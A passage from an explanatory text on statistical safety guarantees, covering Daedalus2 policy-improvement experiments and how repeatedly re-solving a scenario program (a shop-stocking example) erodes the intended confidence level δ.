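For practical use, however, they recommend Daedalus2, which keeps all the test data, because they expect the benefit of a growing test set to outweigh the small bias. Their experiments used a grid puzzle, a simulated car climbing a hill, and a model of online advertising built from company data. With δ = 0.05, Daedalus2 wrongly accepted policies less than 0.6% of the time in the car problem and never in the other two. These results are encouraging, but the initial policies left room for improvement, so many candidates may have been safe anyway. The advertising results also came from only ten trials.

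Repeating the procedure also made learning more efficient, because better policies generated more useful data. After 200 attempts at the hill, the versions using approximate bounds scored between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single run on the same amount of data.

### Re-solving a scenario program

A planner can undermine a scenario program in the same way by solving it again until the answer looks good. Suppose the shop draws 59 demands by computer, stocks enough to meet the highest, and finds that too expensive. It repeats this with new draws until it has ten solutions, then picks the lowest. Each solution has a 4.8% chance of carrying a risk above 5%, but for the lowest of the ten that chance is 39%. The lowest solution tends to come from the sample with the fewest high demands, so picking it makes the error that δ is supposed to limit more likely.

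The shop would do better to combine all 590 draws and stock enough to meet the 21st highest demand. That is about 136 units, compared with about 134 for the lowest of the ten solutions, and it restores the 95% confidence.

If samples are easy to get, the planner can instead make δ so small that repetition hardly matters. The shop needs only 449 draws per solution for δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the probability that any of a million such solutions fails is then at most one in 10,000. A shop that relies on its own sales records can't draw new samples at will. It can still use this δ if it has 449 days of records, but it must choose which versions of its problem to try before seeing how they perform on those records.
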